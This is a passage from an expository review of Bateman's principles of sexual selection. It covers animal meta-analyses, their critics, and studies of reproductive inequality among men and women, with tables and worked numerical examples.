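Janicke, Häderer and colleagues tested all three of Bateman's principles in *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (2016). They screened 2,181 studies and kept 72, which covered 66 species. Each study had to report figures for both sexes, because researchers who measure only one sex may have picked the sex in which they expected to find selection.

Janicke and colleagues left out Bateman's own experiment because repeating it had exposed problems. Their results therefore do not depend on his data, though people often miss this in public debate. According to *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy* (2026), even popular science books still use the flaws in Bateman's work as key arguments in disputes about sex differences.

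To compare the spread in offspring number, Janicke and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They divided the male value by the female value, took the natural logarithm, and found an average of 0.432. Undoing the logarithm gives a ratio of 1.54. The opportunity for selection (*I*) is the square of the coefficient of variation, so its ratio is 1.54², or about 2.4. The same steps convert the result for the opportunity for sexual selection (Is):

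| Measure | Estimates | Male value ÷ female value | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, *I* | 81 | 2.4 | 1.1 to 5.0 | 0.022 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection, Is | 88 | 1.35 | 0.73 to 2.5 | 0.343 |

On average, males vary more than females in number of offspring, as Bateman's first principle states. His second principle remains unsettled because the interval for Is includes both equality between the sexes and a value 2.5 times as high in males. Less precise studies tended to report a larger male excess in Is, which suggests that some studies with the opposite result went unpublished. The true average may therefore be lower than 1.35.

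The two results are compatible because males can vary more than females in number of offspring without varying more in number of mates, as they did in Bateman's published bottle.

The Bateman gradient was also steeper in males (P = 0.033). Here Janicke and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *d*, which averaged 0.344 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.66. This does not mean that the male slope was 34% steeper. They calculated *d* from each study's statistical test of the difference between the slopes, so it expresses that difference relative to the scatter in the data. Roughly,

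*d* = *t* × √(1 ÷ number of males + 1 ÷ number of females),

where *t* is the test statistic. In a study with 30 animals of each sex, a *d* of 0.344 corresponds to a *t* of 1.3, well short of the 2 or so that a significant result requires. Even with 70 of each sex, a study would have only about an even chance of detecting an average difference. A single study that finds no significant sex difference in slope is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

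A later analysis gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Janicke compared the correlation between number of mates and number of offspring in 48 of these species. It averaged 0.66 in males and 0.38 in females, and the sexes differed clearly (P < 0.001). Multiplying a correlation by √(*I* ÷ Is) turns it into a relative slope. With the average ratios from the earlier meta-analysis, the male slope comes out at

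(0.66 ÷ 0.38) × (1.54 ÷ 1.16) ≈ 2.3

times the female slope, and the male Jones index at about 2.7 times the female one. These are rough figures, because they combine averages from different sets of species and ignore wide margins of error. They suggest that males typically gain about twice as much from an additional mate, with a substantial gain for females as well.

### Why species differ

An average of this kind is a poor guide to any particular species. Janicke and colleagues tested whether the sex difference was consistent across species. For the opportunity for selection, their test statistic was 731, compared with about 80 expected if every species had the same sex difference and results varied only through sampling error. By a standard formula, about 89% of the variation between estimates was not due to sampling error. The corresponding figures were 91% for Is and 86% for the gradient.

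Species in which females compete for males, such as some pipefishes, are at one end of the range. *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients* (Lehtonen, Parker and Whittington, 2024) shows mathematically how a limit on the number of eggs or embryos a parent can carry may reverse the usual gradients.

Species resemble each other partly because they share ancestors. Ten species of fruit fly, for example, may all have inherited the same mating habits from one ancestor, so they are not ten independent tests of a theory. Janicke and colleagues therefore built a family tree of the species in their analysis and used a statistical model that accounts for similar results among close relatives. The ratios in the table include this correction, which is one reason their intervals are so wide. The correction also reduces the influence of heavily studied groups, but it cannot make up for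 groups that nobody has studied.

In an analysis that ignored ancestry, bony fishes stood out because their average sex difference was close to zero, both for the opportunity for selection (*I*) and for the Bateman gradient. Fathers provide the care in many fishes, and which parent provides care was an important predictor across the whole sample. Whether care came from neither parent, the father, the mother or both accounted for about 20% of the variation in the sex difference in *I*, 15% for the opportunity for sexual selection (*Is*) and 32% for the gradient. Male values exceeded female values most where only mothers provided care.

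*Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection* reanalysed nearly the same species and also found that care predicted the sex difference. It scored care on a five-point scale in the 37 species that provide any. Converting one of its fitted lines to ratios, for species in which males and females are the same size and invest equally in sex cells, gives:

| Who cares for the young | Male *I* ÷ female *I* |
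|---|---|
| Mother only | 4.6 |
| Both about equally | 1.8 |
| Father only | 0.7 |

When fathers provide all the care, the model predicts that females vary slightly more than males in number of offspring. The model's ratios are approximate, partly because the researchers estimated missing values from related species. Without those estimates, care still predicted the sex differences in *I* and *I*s, but it no longer significantly predicted the difference in the Bateman gradient (P = 0.19).

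The association between parental care and sexual selection does not show which came first. Care by mothers could intensify competition among males, as Trivers argued, but success in competition could also lead males to provide less care. Care also cannot be the whole explanation, since Janicke and colleagues point out that males are under stronger sexual selection in some species where neither parent provides care.

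### How much of the male excess is inherited

Even if the opportunity for selection is 2.4 times as high in males, selection need not be 2.4 times as strong. Some males have many offspring because they meet receptive females by chance, and mistakes in identifying fathers can make the number of offspring per male look more variable than it is. Winkler, Moiron and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Stronger net selection on males across animals* (2021) by comparing genetic variation in offspring number between the sexes.

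The method compares relatives: if half-brothers raised by different mothers resemble each other in offspring number more than unrelated males do, some of the variation is probably inherited. Lucky encounters with females and laboratory errors in assigning fathers do not make relatives more alike. Genetic variation also matters because selection cannot change a population without it, as Fisher had argued.

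Winkler and colleagues found 55 studies of 26 species that had estimated genetic variation in both sexes, using pedigrees, inbred lines or controlled breeding. They compared coefficients of variation for offspring number and, as a check, for lifespan, which competition for mates should affect less. The table gives the male value minus the female value, with 95% intervals:

| Trait and species | All variation | Genetic variation |
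|---|---|---|
| Offspring number, all species | 0.234 (0.149 to 0.322) | 0.086 (0.043 to 0.128) |
| Offspring number, polygamous species | 0.312 (0.207 to 0.417) | 0.119 (0.068 to 0.170) |
| Offspring number, monogamous species | −0.012 (−0.063 to 0.035) | −0.015 (−0.080 to 0.046) |
| Lifespan, all species | −0.005 (−0.031 to 0.021) | 0.017 (−0.006 to 0.040) |

Males had more genetic variation in offspring number, so luck cannot explain the whole difference between the sexes. A plausible reason is that many harmful mutations make an animal generally weaker. A weak female may lay fewer eggs, while a weak male may also lose to rivals or fail to attract a mate, so the same mutation would reduce his number of offspring more.

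The comparison of mating systems fits this explanation, because the sex difference appeared in polygamous species, where competition for mates should be stronger, but not in monogamous ones. However, only six of the 26 species were monogamous, and monogamy had evolved from polygamy only three separate times among them. Winkler and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. They also measured all selection on offspring number together, so their main result does not separate competition for mates from other ways genes affect reproduction.

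In their data, the ordinary measure, total variation in offspring number, explained only 3% of the differences in genetic variation among males and 1% among females. After allowing for shared ancestry, the figures were 7% and 13%. Selection on males may therefore be weak even in a species where they vary greatly in offspring number, and the ratio of 2.4 is a poor guide to how much stronger selection on males is.

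*Selection in males purges the mutation load on female fitness* (2021) reports that outbred males had 1.24 times the genetic variance of outbred females, but 5.6 times the variance not explained by genes.

Measuring selection on traits is a more direct test, because a steep Bateman gradient cannot show that any trait helped males win mates. *Female‐specific resource limitation does not make the opportunity for selection more female* (2020) describes a collection of 865 estimates of selection on traits in wild populations, which Singh and Punzalan published in 2018. Selection was generally stronger in males, mainly because of traits related to mating success.

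The evidence on body size is mixed. The reanalysis of 64 species found no relationship between the sex difference in selection and the sex difference in size. *Pre‐Copulatory Sexual Selection Predicts Sexual Size Dimorphism* (Winkler 2024) combined comparative studies and did find a link. Size is an imperfect sign of sexual selection because larger females often lay more eggs, and in some species small, agile males do better than large ones.

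A male that keeps rivals away from females, or from the food and nesting sites that females need, should be able to monopolise matings. If this usually worked, then in species with such behaviour the number of mates should vary more among males and less among females. Macedo-Rego, Jennions and Santos (2024), in *Does the potential strength of sexual selection differ between mating systems*, tested this with 1,026 estimates from 109 species. Defence made no overall difference to the opportunity for sexual selection in either sex, in competition before or after mating.

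The most extreme values for males came from species in which males defend females or territory, such as elephant seals, so some males do exclude their rivals. But in most species females mate with several males despite the guarding. Macedo-Rego and colleagues used only measures of the opportunity for selection, which set upper limits on its strength, so actual selection could still differ between species with and without defence. Even so, their result makes it risky to infer that males gain a large reproductive advantage just because they fight over females or territory.

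### Females with several mates

Bateman's better-known graph showed a flat line for females, and many later biologists took this to be the general rule. Fromonteil and colleagues tested it with 120 estimates from 77 species. Because the original studies measured slopes on different scales, they converted all of them to correlations between a female's number of mates and her number of offspring:

| Estimates included | Number | Species | Average correlation | 95% interval |
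|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring shared ancestry | 120 | 77 | 0.41 | 0.34 to 0.48 |
| All, allowing for shared ancestry | 120 | 77 | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| Only females that mated | 79 | 58 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Mates inferred from parentage | 79 | 56 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Only observed matings | 43 | 24 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.40 |

The estimates in the last three rows also account for shared ancestry among species. The fairest test of whether the slope for females is flat excludes females that never mated, because including them makes the slope steeper. Among females that did mate, the correlation was still 0.33.

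Counting only observed matings avoids the inflation caused by inferring mates from parentage, and it weakens the relationship considerably. At a correlation of 0.50, number of mates accounts for 25% of the variation in females' offspring number, compared with about 5% at 0.23. Fromonteil and colleagues applied these restrictions one at a time, so the 0.23 may still partly reflect the inclusion of females that never mated. Fifteen of the 43 estimates also counted matings instead of partners, so some females could have scored highly by mating repeatedly with one male.

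The average slope for females is still above zero with every counting method. On average across species, females with more mates therefore tend to have more offspring, although the relationship is flat in some species, including the fruit flies whose matings McDonald and colleagues observed.

Females can have more offspring when they have more mates, even if males gain more from each extra mate. Suppose a second mate increases a female's offspring by 20% and a male's by 80%. Males would then have more reason to compete for mates. Females might not need to compete, because there would usually be a male willing to mate with them. Fromonteil and colleagues make a similar point to explain why showy ornaments and weapons are rarer in females even though females with more mates tend to have more offspring.

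In *Is more always better when it comes to mating?*, a commentary on these results, Kokko and Jennions (2023) caution against concluding that females usually benefit from mating again. In their main example, which concerns body size, small females lay 50 eggs and large ones lay 100, and one mating is enough to fertilise all of a female's eggs. If males prefer large females, each large female may end up with two mates and each small female with one. The slope of offspring number against number of mates is then 50 offspring per additional mate, even though no female gains anything from a second mating.

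Even in a species where females that mate more have more offspring, females could have more offspring if they mated less. Seminal fluid can be toxic, and female weevils kick males to dislodge them. A slope relating mating to offspring number across females of different quality will not reveal this harm, because the best females attract the most attention from males.

Fromonteil and colleagues found a pattern that suggests females benefit from having more mates. The correlation between a female's number of mates and her reproductive success averaged 0.41 in 61 species in which most breeding females had several mates and 0.22 in 16 species in which most had one. They concluded that females evolved to take more mates where doing so increased their reproductive success. They also saw this as evidence against two other explanations, that females give in because resisting males is more harmful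 than mating, and that they inherit from their fathers a high mating rate that selection favoured in males.

That conclusion is too strong. Kokko and Jennions suggest that the same pattern could come from a mixture of species, some where females gain from mating more and others where females may receive too much male attention and escape only part of it. There is also a statistical reason to expect the pattern, because a correlation tends to be weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies, and the number of mates hardly varies where nearly every female has exactly one.

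Experiments that assign mates can separate these possibilities. According to Kokko and Jennions, some of these experiments have shown that females can have more successful broods by mating with several males. Fromonteil and colleagues cite comparative studies of insects and birds in which the benefits seem to be mostly direct, such as food, territory or help with the young. The evidence that females gain better genes for their offspring is mixed.

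The junglefowl and quail experiments, however, found no benefit from having a variety of mates in itself. Females of many species probably gain from additional matings, but likely by less than the average correlation of 0.38 suggests.

### Disputes about the cross-species evidence

Roughgarden (2025), in *Explaining sex*, rejects sexual selection theory as a whole and proposes replacing it with what she calls social selection, in which animals cooperate and bargain over the work of raising offspring and local conditions determine what each sex does. In one of her examples, male katydids give females a nutritious package along with their sperm, and when other food is scarce, females compete for males to get it. When food becomes plentiful, the usual roles return.

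She argues that Janicke and colleagues overgeneralised from a selective sample of 66 species. The sample contains no monogamous seabirds, such as albatrosses or penguins, and a different set of species could have given a different result. She also objects that the bony fishes showed no sex difference, and that nobody recorded whether the males in the sampled species were eager and the females choosy.

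The objection about the sample is reasonable. Biologists did not choose these species at random, so the average of 2.4 applies to the animals they studied, not to animals in general. Adding many monogamous birds would probably bring it closer to 1. However, Janicke and colleagues limited their conclusion to polygamous species, although their title did not, and Bateman had also made an exception for strict monogamy. The fishes are a weaker objection because Janicke and colleagues themselves reported finding no male bias in them, and that result is unsurprising in a group where fathers often provide the care.

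Roughgarden adds that the study shows only that species with a steeper gradient in males outnumber those with a steeper gradient in females, which she says biologists already knew. Here she accepts the pattern that Bateman predicted and disputes only what it means. Her point about behaviour is a stronger objection to the title's claim about "Darwinian sex roles", because counts of mates and offspring cannot show which sex courts, refuses or fights.

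Janicke and colleagues responded to the complaint about selective sampling by arguing that the true male bias may be larger than the average suggests. Biologists like to test a rule on apparent exceptions, they reasoned, so species in which females compete for males are probably overrepresented. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how researchers choose species. The team also found no sign that researchers had withheld unwelcome results on *I* or the gradient, though a check for missing studies cannot show whether the species studied are typical.

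Other critics suspect that researchers see what they expect to see. Zuleyma Tang-Martínez has argued that Bateman's principles are at best hypotheses, and she and Brandt Ryder complained that textbooks had turned Bateman's findings into dogma. Fromonteil and colleagues did find that studies of competition among males and choice by females vastly outnumber studies of competition among females and choice by males.

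Pollo and Kasumovic, in *Let's talk about sex*, looked for such expectations by asking 1,057 people, most of them researchers with doctorates, how often males and females of other species compete, choose mates, care for young and mate with several partners. People who had spent most of their lives in countries with more gender inequality reported larger differences between the sexes, in line with the traditional roles. Respondents who had studied choosy males, competing females or caring fathers saw the sexes as more alike. The respondents' own age and gender made little difference to their answers.

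The survey shows that beliefs about animals vary with background, but not which beliefs are mistaken. Someone who has studied caring fathers may simply know of more species that have them. The data in the meta-analyses are largely parentage tests and counts of offspring, so expectations are more likely to have affected which species and questions researchers chose than how many young a DNA test assigned to a male.

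The way mates were counted may be a more serious problem. Two thirds of the counts that Janicke and colleagues used were inferred from parentage, which steepens the slope. They replied that this affects both sexes and so need not distort the difference between them. In the junglefowl, however, including observed matings nearly halved the gap between the male and female slopes. If other species are similar, the estimated average sex difference in slope is too large. Combining more studies would not correct this, because averaging reduces random error but does not remove a bias the studies share.

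Patricia Gowaty and others have proposed models in which chance and circumstances, rather than fixed roles, shape the behaviour of both sexes. Janicke and colleagues argued that such models predict no consistent sex difference, so their results reject chance and environment as a complete explanation. This argument counts against a model in which the sexes start out the same, but not against Sutherland's, in which females' longer wait between matings creates a consistent sex difference without any competition. The extra genetic variation in males and the selection on measured traits are better evidence against pure chance.

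The meta-analyses provide less support for Bateman's claim about the cause. Besides having larger sex cells, females may differ from males in pregnancy, care and the time they need between matings, and any of these other differences could be the more immediate cause. Janicke and colleagues reasoned that any consistent difference in sexual selection must ultimately come from anisogamy, the difference in sex cell size, because biologists use it to define the sexes. But that definition only determines which animals count as male and does not show why sexual selection differs between the sexes.

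Janicke later acknowledged that the evidence for the role of anisogamy is only correlational. He wrote that biologists would ideally compare lineages in which eggs and sperm evolved independently.

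## Variation in offspring number among men and women

Researchers cannot assign people spouses in an experiment, so tests of Bateman's principles in humans rely on records of births and marriages. Men usually vary more than women in number of children, but the difference is small compared with other mammals. Whether men gain more children than women do from additional partners depends heavily on how researchers count partners.

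### Eighteen populations

Brown and colleagues collected figures for 18 populations, ranging from Scandinavian parishes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to hunter-gatherers in Africa and South America. They divided the variance in number of children among men by the variance among women. The ratio ran from 0.79 in historical Finland to 4.75 among the Dogon of Mali. Men varied more on average (P = 0.001), but the ratio differed with the marriage system:

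| Marriage system | Populations | Male ÷ female variance, range | Median | Male *I* ÷ female *I*, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monogamy | 6 | 0.79 to 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Serial monogamy | 3 | 1.24 to 4.22 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| Polygyny (men may have several wives) | 9 | 1.14 to 4.75 | 2.31 | 1.5 |

The ratio of variances did not differ reliably from 1 in the monogamous populations but was clearly higher in the polygynous ones (P = 0.003).

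The medians in the last column, recalculated from the published means and variances, show a much smaller contrast. In many of the samples, men and women have different mean numbers of children. Dogon men averaged 6.1 and women 3.2, for example. Brown and colleagues attribute such differences to samples that do not come from closed populations. Because variance tends to rise with the mean, the raw Dogon variance ratio of 4.75 exaggerates the difference between the sexes. Brown and colleagues tried to correct for this with a ratio of opportunities for selection (*I*). *I* is usually defined as variance divided by the square of the mean, but most of their values fit variance divided by the mean. They give a ratio of 2.47 for the Dogon, whereas the usual definition gives 1.28 and also makes the difference between monogamous and polygynous populations no longer statistically reliable (a rank test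 gives a P of about 0.15).

No formula can correct for missing people without information about who they are. If the Dogon sample had left out only childless men, adding about 40 of them to the 44 counted would lower the men's mean to the women's and make the ratio about 6.5. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a single ratio from a sample like this can establish little.

Classifying societies by marriage system is also crude. In about half of the societies that anthropologists class as polygynous, fewer than 5% of men have more than one wife at a time. The classification leaves out how many husbands a woman has over her lifetime. Among the Dobe !Kung of Botswana and the Ache of Paraguay, for example, both women and men have children with several partners.

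Jacob Moorad and colleagues found that sexual selection weakened in Utah as polygamy declined. Live Science's *Polygamy Good for Men, Bad for Women* reports that almost 18% of married Utah men born in 1833 had several wives. The share fell below 1% within a few decades, as Congress and then the Mormon church prohibited the practice. Men with more wives had more children, but with diminishing returns. Michael Wade, one of the researchers, told the NZ Herald that each additional wife reduced the number of children per wife by about one. If a man's only wife would have had eight children, two wives would have 14 between them, three would have 18, and four or five would have 20.

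### Marrying again after a death

Few studies have measured Bateman gradients in humans. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 2024) reviews those from nineteenth-century Utah, the twentieth-century United States, and Sami herders and other Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In all four populations, only men clearly had more children when they had more spouses.

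The studies of historical Finland are less convincing than they look, because people there seldom remarried unless a spouse had died. Suppose a man and a woman each lose their spouse at 42, after having four children. He marries a woman of 28 and has three more children, while she marries a man of 45 and has none. In cases like these, the number of children rises steeply with the number of spouses for men but not for women. The sex difference is real, since men stay fertile for longer and often choose younger second wives, but neither the widower nor the widow gained a second spouse by beating a rival while the first was alive. The man might also have had just as many children if his first wife had lived.

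Health is a likely confounder too. *The Effects of Marital Status, Fertility, and Bereavement on Adult Mortality* reports that, in Utah records, widowers who remarried had lower death rates than those who stayed single, both before and after they lost their wives. Remarriage cannot have caused the earlier difference, so these men were presumably healthier, and perhaps of higher status. Either advantage could have given them more children as well as more wives.

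Having more children may not lead to more descendants in later generations. According to *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, earlier research on preindustrial Finland found that remarriage increased men's number of children but not their number of grandchildren. In the article's data, 87% of men and 90% of women had only one spouse, so remarriage could account for only part of the variation in either sex. Courtiol, Pettay and colleagues (2012) also studied Finns of this period in *Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population*. Borgerhoff Mulder reports that they traced men's greater variation to four sources: survival in early life, whether a man married, how many times he married, and how fertile his wives were.

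### Years married in Mpimbwe

In Mpimbwe, a district of western Tanzania, either spouse can end a marriage, and many men and women marry several times. *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population* (Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross, 2019) uses 20 years of household censuses from one village there. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross counted a couple as married once they lived together, as the Pimbwe, the main group in the area, do. They measured reproductive success as the number of children who survived to age five.

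Among people aged 45 or older, the 171 men averaged 6.2 surviving children and the 176 women 6.0, as the equal-means rule requires. The opportunity for selection (*I*) was 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. This difference disappeared when Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross looked only at people over 55, though that sample was smaller.

They then counted years of marriage separately from the number of spouses, because a man who has had three wives for two years each has had more mates than a man married to one woman for 20 years, but much less time in which to have children. A man who had two wives at once for ten years had 20 marital years. They also weighted each year by the ages of both spouses, using weights estimated from the data, since a year of marriage at 25 usually adds more children than one at 50.

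The table gives the results as elasticities, with 90% intervals. An elasticity of 0.94 means that 1% more years of marriage is associated with 0.94% more children.

| What the model included | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of spouses only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.17) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Weighted years married only | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.05) | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) |
| Both: effect of number of spouses | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.02) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.18) |
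| Both: effect of weighted years | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |

The number of spouses alone barely predicted the number of children in either sex. Years of marriage predicted it strongly, and more so in men. In a model that included both, doubling the years of marriage was associated with about 97% more children for men and 48% more for women. Doubling the number of spouses, with years of marriage held constant, was associated with about 8% fewer children for men and 7% more for women.

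Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross suggest that women leave unreliable providers for better ones and that their former in-laws may keep helping the children. Men may lose because they divide their resources among more households, or because those whose wives leave them were already poor partners. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because women who bear children easily may attract more husbands, as productive hens attracted more cocks in the junglefowl experiment.

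Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross present the result for years of marriage as support for Bateman's third principle, but Bateman's principle concerned the number of mates, and by that measure the men's and women's slopes were both close to zero and did not differ. Years of marriage may also partly result from having children, since childless couples in many cultures are more likely to divorce. Still, distinguishing years of marriage from number of mates is useful for a species in which couples raise several children together over many years. Nicholas Blurton Jones found a similar sex difference among Tanzania's Hadza hunter-gatherers. Men who spent more of their adult lives married had more children, whereas years of marriage had no consistent effect on women's success in keeping children alive.

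### Partners and income in Finland

The largest study comes from Finland, where most people use contraception and fathers do much of the child care. Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues (2023), in *A matter of time*, used population registers covering 219,086 people born in Finland between 1969 and 1972 who had lived there since the year they turned 18. They counted the marriages, cohabitations of more than 90 days, and children that each person had had by age 46. The registers infer cohabitation from shared addresses, so they miss partners who never lived together and may include some flatmates. Fewer than 5% of births in Finland are to parents who are not living together.

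On average, men varied more than women in both number of children and number of partners, but the difference depended on income. At the 25th centile of income, the opportunity for selection was 1.71 for men and 0.68 for women. At high incomes, it was lower for men than for women.

Men and women with more partners tended to have more children. The standardized slopes, which are nearly the same as correlations, averaged 0.157 for men and 0.061 for women. The gap narrowed as income rose and disappeared in the highest income quarter. Both average slopes are very small; across 48 animal species, the averages were 0.66 for males and 0.38 for females. In Finland, number of partners accounted for only about 2% of the variation in men's number of children and less than 0.5% of the variation in women's.

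Even these weak slopes came mainly from the 8% of people who had never lived with a partner and who rarely had children. An invented group of 100 people illustrates the effect:

| Partners | People | Children each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 62 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.8 |

A line fitted to the data for all 100 people rises by 0.45 children per partner, although people with two partners have fewer children than those with one. When Andersson and colleagues excluded people who had never had a partner, the slope was negative for both sexes.

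Men in the lowest quarter of incomes were the exception. Those who had lived with five or more partners had almost 0.5 more children than those who had lived with one. Women in the same quarter showed practically no difference. In the highest quarter, both men and women with five or more partners had about 0.5 fewer children. (The slope printed for the poorest men, 0.63, is probably a misprint, because it is far too steep to fit these figures.)

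Andersson and colleagues conclude that Bateman's third principle does not hold universally, because the principle concerns gaining further mates, not the difference between having a mate and having none. That reading is too narrow, because failing to find any partner is the most complete way to lose a competition for mates, and leaving out people without partners removes part of what sexual selection could act on. The results suggest that finding one partner matters a great deal for most Finnish men, but finding a second does not.

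The number of years people had lived with a partner predicted how many children they had better than the number of partners did. More years meant more children, and this relationship was stronger in men in all four income groups. Once Andersson and colleagues adjusted for those years, the number of partners made no difference. This may explain the exception among poor men, whose relationships tended to be short. One brief relationship leaves little time to have children, and later relationships add to that time.

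Income is an imperfect way to group people here. Andersson and colleagues measured it at ages 44 to 46, after most had finished having children, so fatherhood may have affected men's earnings as well as the reverse. Social differences can also have opposite associations with number of children in men and women. In *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, Meitern and Hõrak (2025) found that among people born since the 1950s, men with more education had more children, whereas women with only primary education had the most.

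### Missing and misassigned fathers

A child's mother is usually obvious, but records can omit the father or name the wrong man. Suppose ten men each have four children, but the records list no father for one man's children. The men's actual opportunity for selection is zero, but calculated from the records it would be 0.11. This error can be detected with the equal-means rule, because the men would average 3.6 recorded children and the mothers 4.

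Finland's registers list a father for about 98% of births. In an older cohort, fewer than 1.5% of men's children were born after the father was 46. Surveys are less reliable than registers because men may not report children from earlier relationships.

The rule cannot detect a child credited to the wrong man, since the total for men stays the same. If a man with two wives has 12 recorded children but an unmarried neighbour fathered three of them, the true numbers are nine and three, and the records exaggerate inequality among men. If he instead fathered some of his neighbours' recorded children, the records understate it. In most closely studied populations, fewer than 10% of children have a father other than their mother's partner. But among the Himba, polygynous herders in southern Africa, many women openly have other partners, which may spread fatherhood more evenly than marriage records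 suggest.

Counting only partners with whom a person had children steepens the Bateman slope, as it did in junglefowl. Fromonteil and colleagues warn that this bias is strongest in species with few offspring, and humans have few. Borgerhoff Mulder notes that people who have children with more than one partner tend to have about half a child more than other parents. That difference cannot show that changing partners increases fertility, especially because these parents also tend to start having children younger. The studies in Mpimbwe and Finland avoided this bias by including childless relationships.

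### Humans among mammals

Comparing humans with other species requires a measure that works for a seal observed for three seasons as well as for a woman of 60. Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020), in *The multinomial index*, introduced one, written *M*. It adjusts for how long each individual could have been reproducing and subtracts the inequality expected if everyone had offspring at the same underlying rate. Luck alone would then make the variance about equal to the mean, so when everyone has had equal time,

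*M* ≈ *I* − 1 ÷ mean number of offspring.

For the older people in Mpimbwe, the index is roughly 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 for men and 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04 for women. Births distributed at random could therefore account for about half of the inequality among the men and most of it among the women. The index does not remove every effect of luck, because it treats each birth as independent, while a male who happens to meet a receptive female may father her whole litter.

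Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, calculated *M* for 80,223 people in 90 societies and for 49 other mammal species. Men had children somewhat more unequally than women did, even in societies that require monogamy. But inequality among men was lower than among males of other mammals on average, and so was the difference between the sexes. Inequality among women was about average for female mammals. (Borgerhoff Mulder's 2024 review describes unusually high inequality among women, but it relies on an earlier version of this analysis.)

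A fairer test compares like with like. The next table sets 14 human societies in which polygyny is common against 41 polygynous mammal species. Ross and colleagues took square roots of *M* to reduce the influence of extreme species, so the differences are on that scale, with 89% intervals:

| Measure | Humans minus other mammals |
|---|---|
| Inequality among males | −0.59 (−0.87 to −0.32) |
| Inequality among females | 0.20 (−0.05 to 0.43) |
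| Male minus female inequality | −0.80 (−1.03 to −0.53) |

Even where men commonly have several wives, the sex difference is much smaller than in other polygynous mammals. But humans are not outliers. The Santa Fe Institute, where several of the researchers work, says that some mammals, including bottlenose dolphins, have less reproductive inequality than humans.

Inequality in offspring number among men was not reliably lower in the 43 societies that required monogamy than in those that allowed or favoured polygyny. The sex difference in inequality was larger where polygyny was common, partly because women there had more equal numbers of children. Classifying societies by marriage rules is crude and may have hidden some of the effect on men. In 19 populations with data on the proportion of women who shared a husband, inequality among men increased with that proportion.

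Ross and colleagues tested two explanations for the small sex difference in humans. The first is that children need food, land or other resources from their fathers, which a man with several wives has to divide. Suppose the number of children each wife raises is proportional to her share of his resources raised to the power *μ*. A man with *n* wives then raises

*n* × (1 ÷ *n*)^*μ* = *n*^(1 − *μ*)

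times as many children as he would with one. If his resources matter little (*μ* = 0.2), a second wife gives him 74% more children. If they matter a great deal (*μ* = 0.9), she gives him only 7% more. This fits the comparison with polygynous mammals, whose males usually provide little for their young. But where resources are both essential and very unequally divided, the same reasoning predicts large differences among females as well, and women did not vary more than female mammals in general.

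The second explanation is that laws and customs prevent rich men from taking as many wives as they could support. This fits the finding that inequality in offspring number hardly differed between foragers, herders and farmers, although wealth is much more unequal in some of these groups than in others. However, offspring numbers were not reliably more equal among men in societies that required monogamy. Ross and colleagues think both explanations are partly right.

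These comparisons count only offspring, and counting grandoffspring can change the result. *The legacy of privilege* (2026) did this for spotted hyenas and found that inequality increased more in females than in males. Among hyenas with ten or more offspring, the correlation between numbers of offspring and grandoffspring was 0.68 for females and 0.31 for males. The article attributes the pattern to social inheritance, the passing of privilege from one generation to the next. Human children may also inherit wealth and standing, but the data from the 90 societies cannot show whether this makes women's reproduction more unequal in the long run.

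## From unequal reproduction to a drive for dominance

Men vary somewhat more than women in number of children, and in many other mammals the difference is larger. Some writers infer from this that selection gave men a drive to outrank one another, because a few men could win many wives. A dominance drive in this sense is a motivation to gain rank or control over others. It differs from rank itself, which an animal can hold without having sought it.

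Several things must be true for unequal reproduction to have produced such a drive:

1. Males that want rank more must tend to get it.
2. Rank must bring more mates.
3. More mates must bring more offspring.
4. The wish for rank must be partly heritable.
5. All of this must have held steadily enough, and for long enough, to change the population.

Bateman's principles cover only the step from mates to offspring. Evidence for the other steps has to come from elsewhere.

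### Selection on a wish for rank

A formula that Jones sets out covers the path from a trait to offspring:

selection through number of mates = covariance of the trait with relative mating success × Bateman gradient.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more mates than average for their sex. If the trait is measured in standard deviations, the result is how far the trait's average shifts when each individual is weighted by its number of offspring.

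Take an invented group of ten males and ten females, with two mates each on average. Five of each sex are keen on rank and score 1, and the other five score −1, so the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Bateman gradient is 0.9 for males and 0.3 for females. The table shows two ways the males' mates could be distributed, and one for the females:

| | Mates of the keen five | Mates of the other five | Covariance | Gradient | Selection |
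|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males, keenness helps | 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Males, keenness makes no difference | 6, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Females | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the keen males have on average 1.2 times the mean number of mates and the others 0.8 times, so the covariance is (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The second row rearranges the same ten numbers of mates among the males, so one male still has six mates, three still have none, and the opportunity for sexual selection (Is) is still 1.0, compared with 0.15 for the females. But here the keen males average no more mates than the others, so differences in number of mates do not select for keenness. If the successful males were larger or had a better sense of smell, selection would favour those traits instead.

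For the males in the first row, the Jones index is 0.9, but the correlation between keenness and number of mates is only 0.2, so selection on keenness is a fifth of the maximum.

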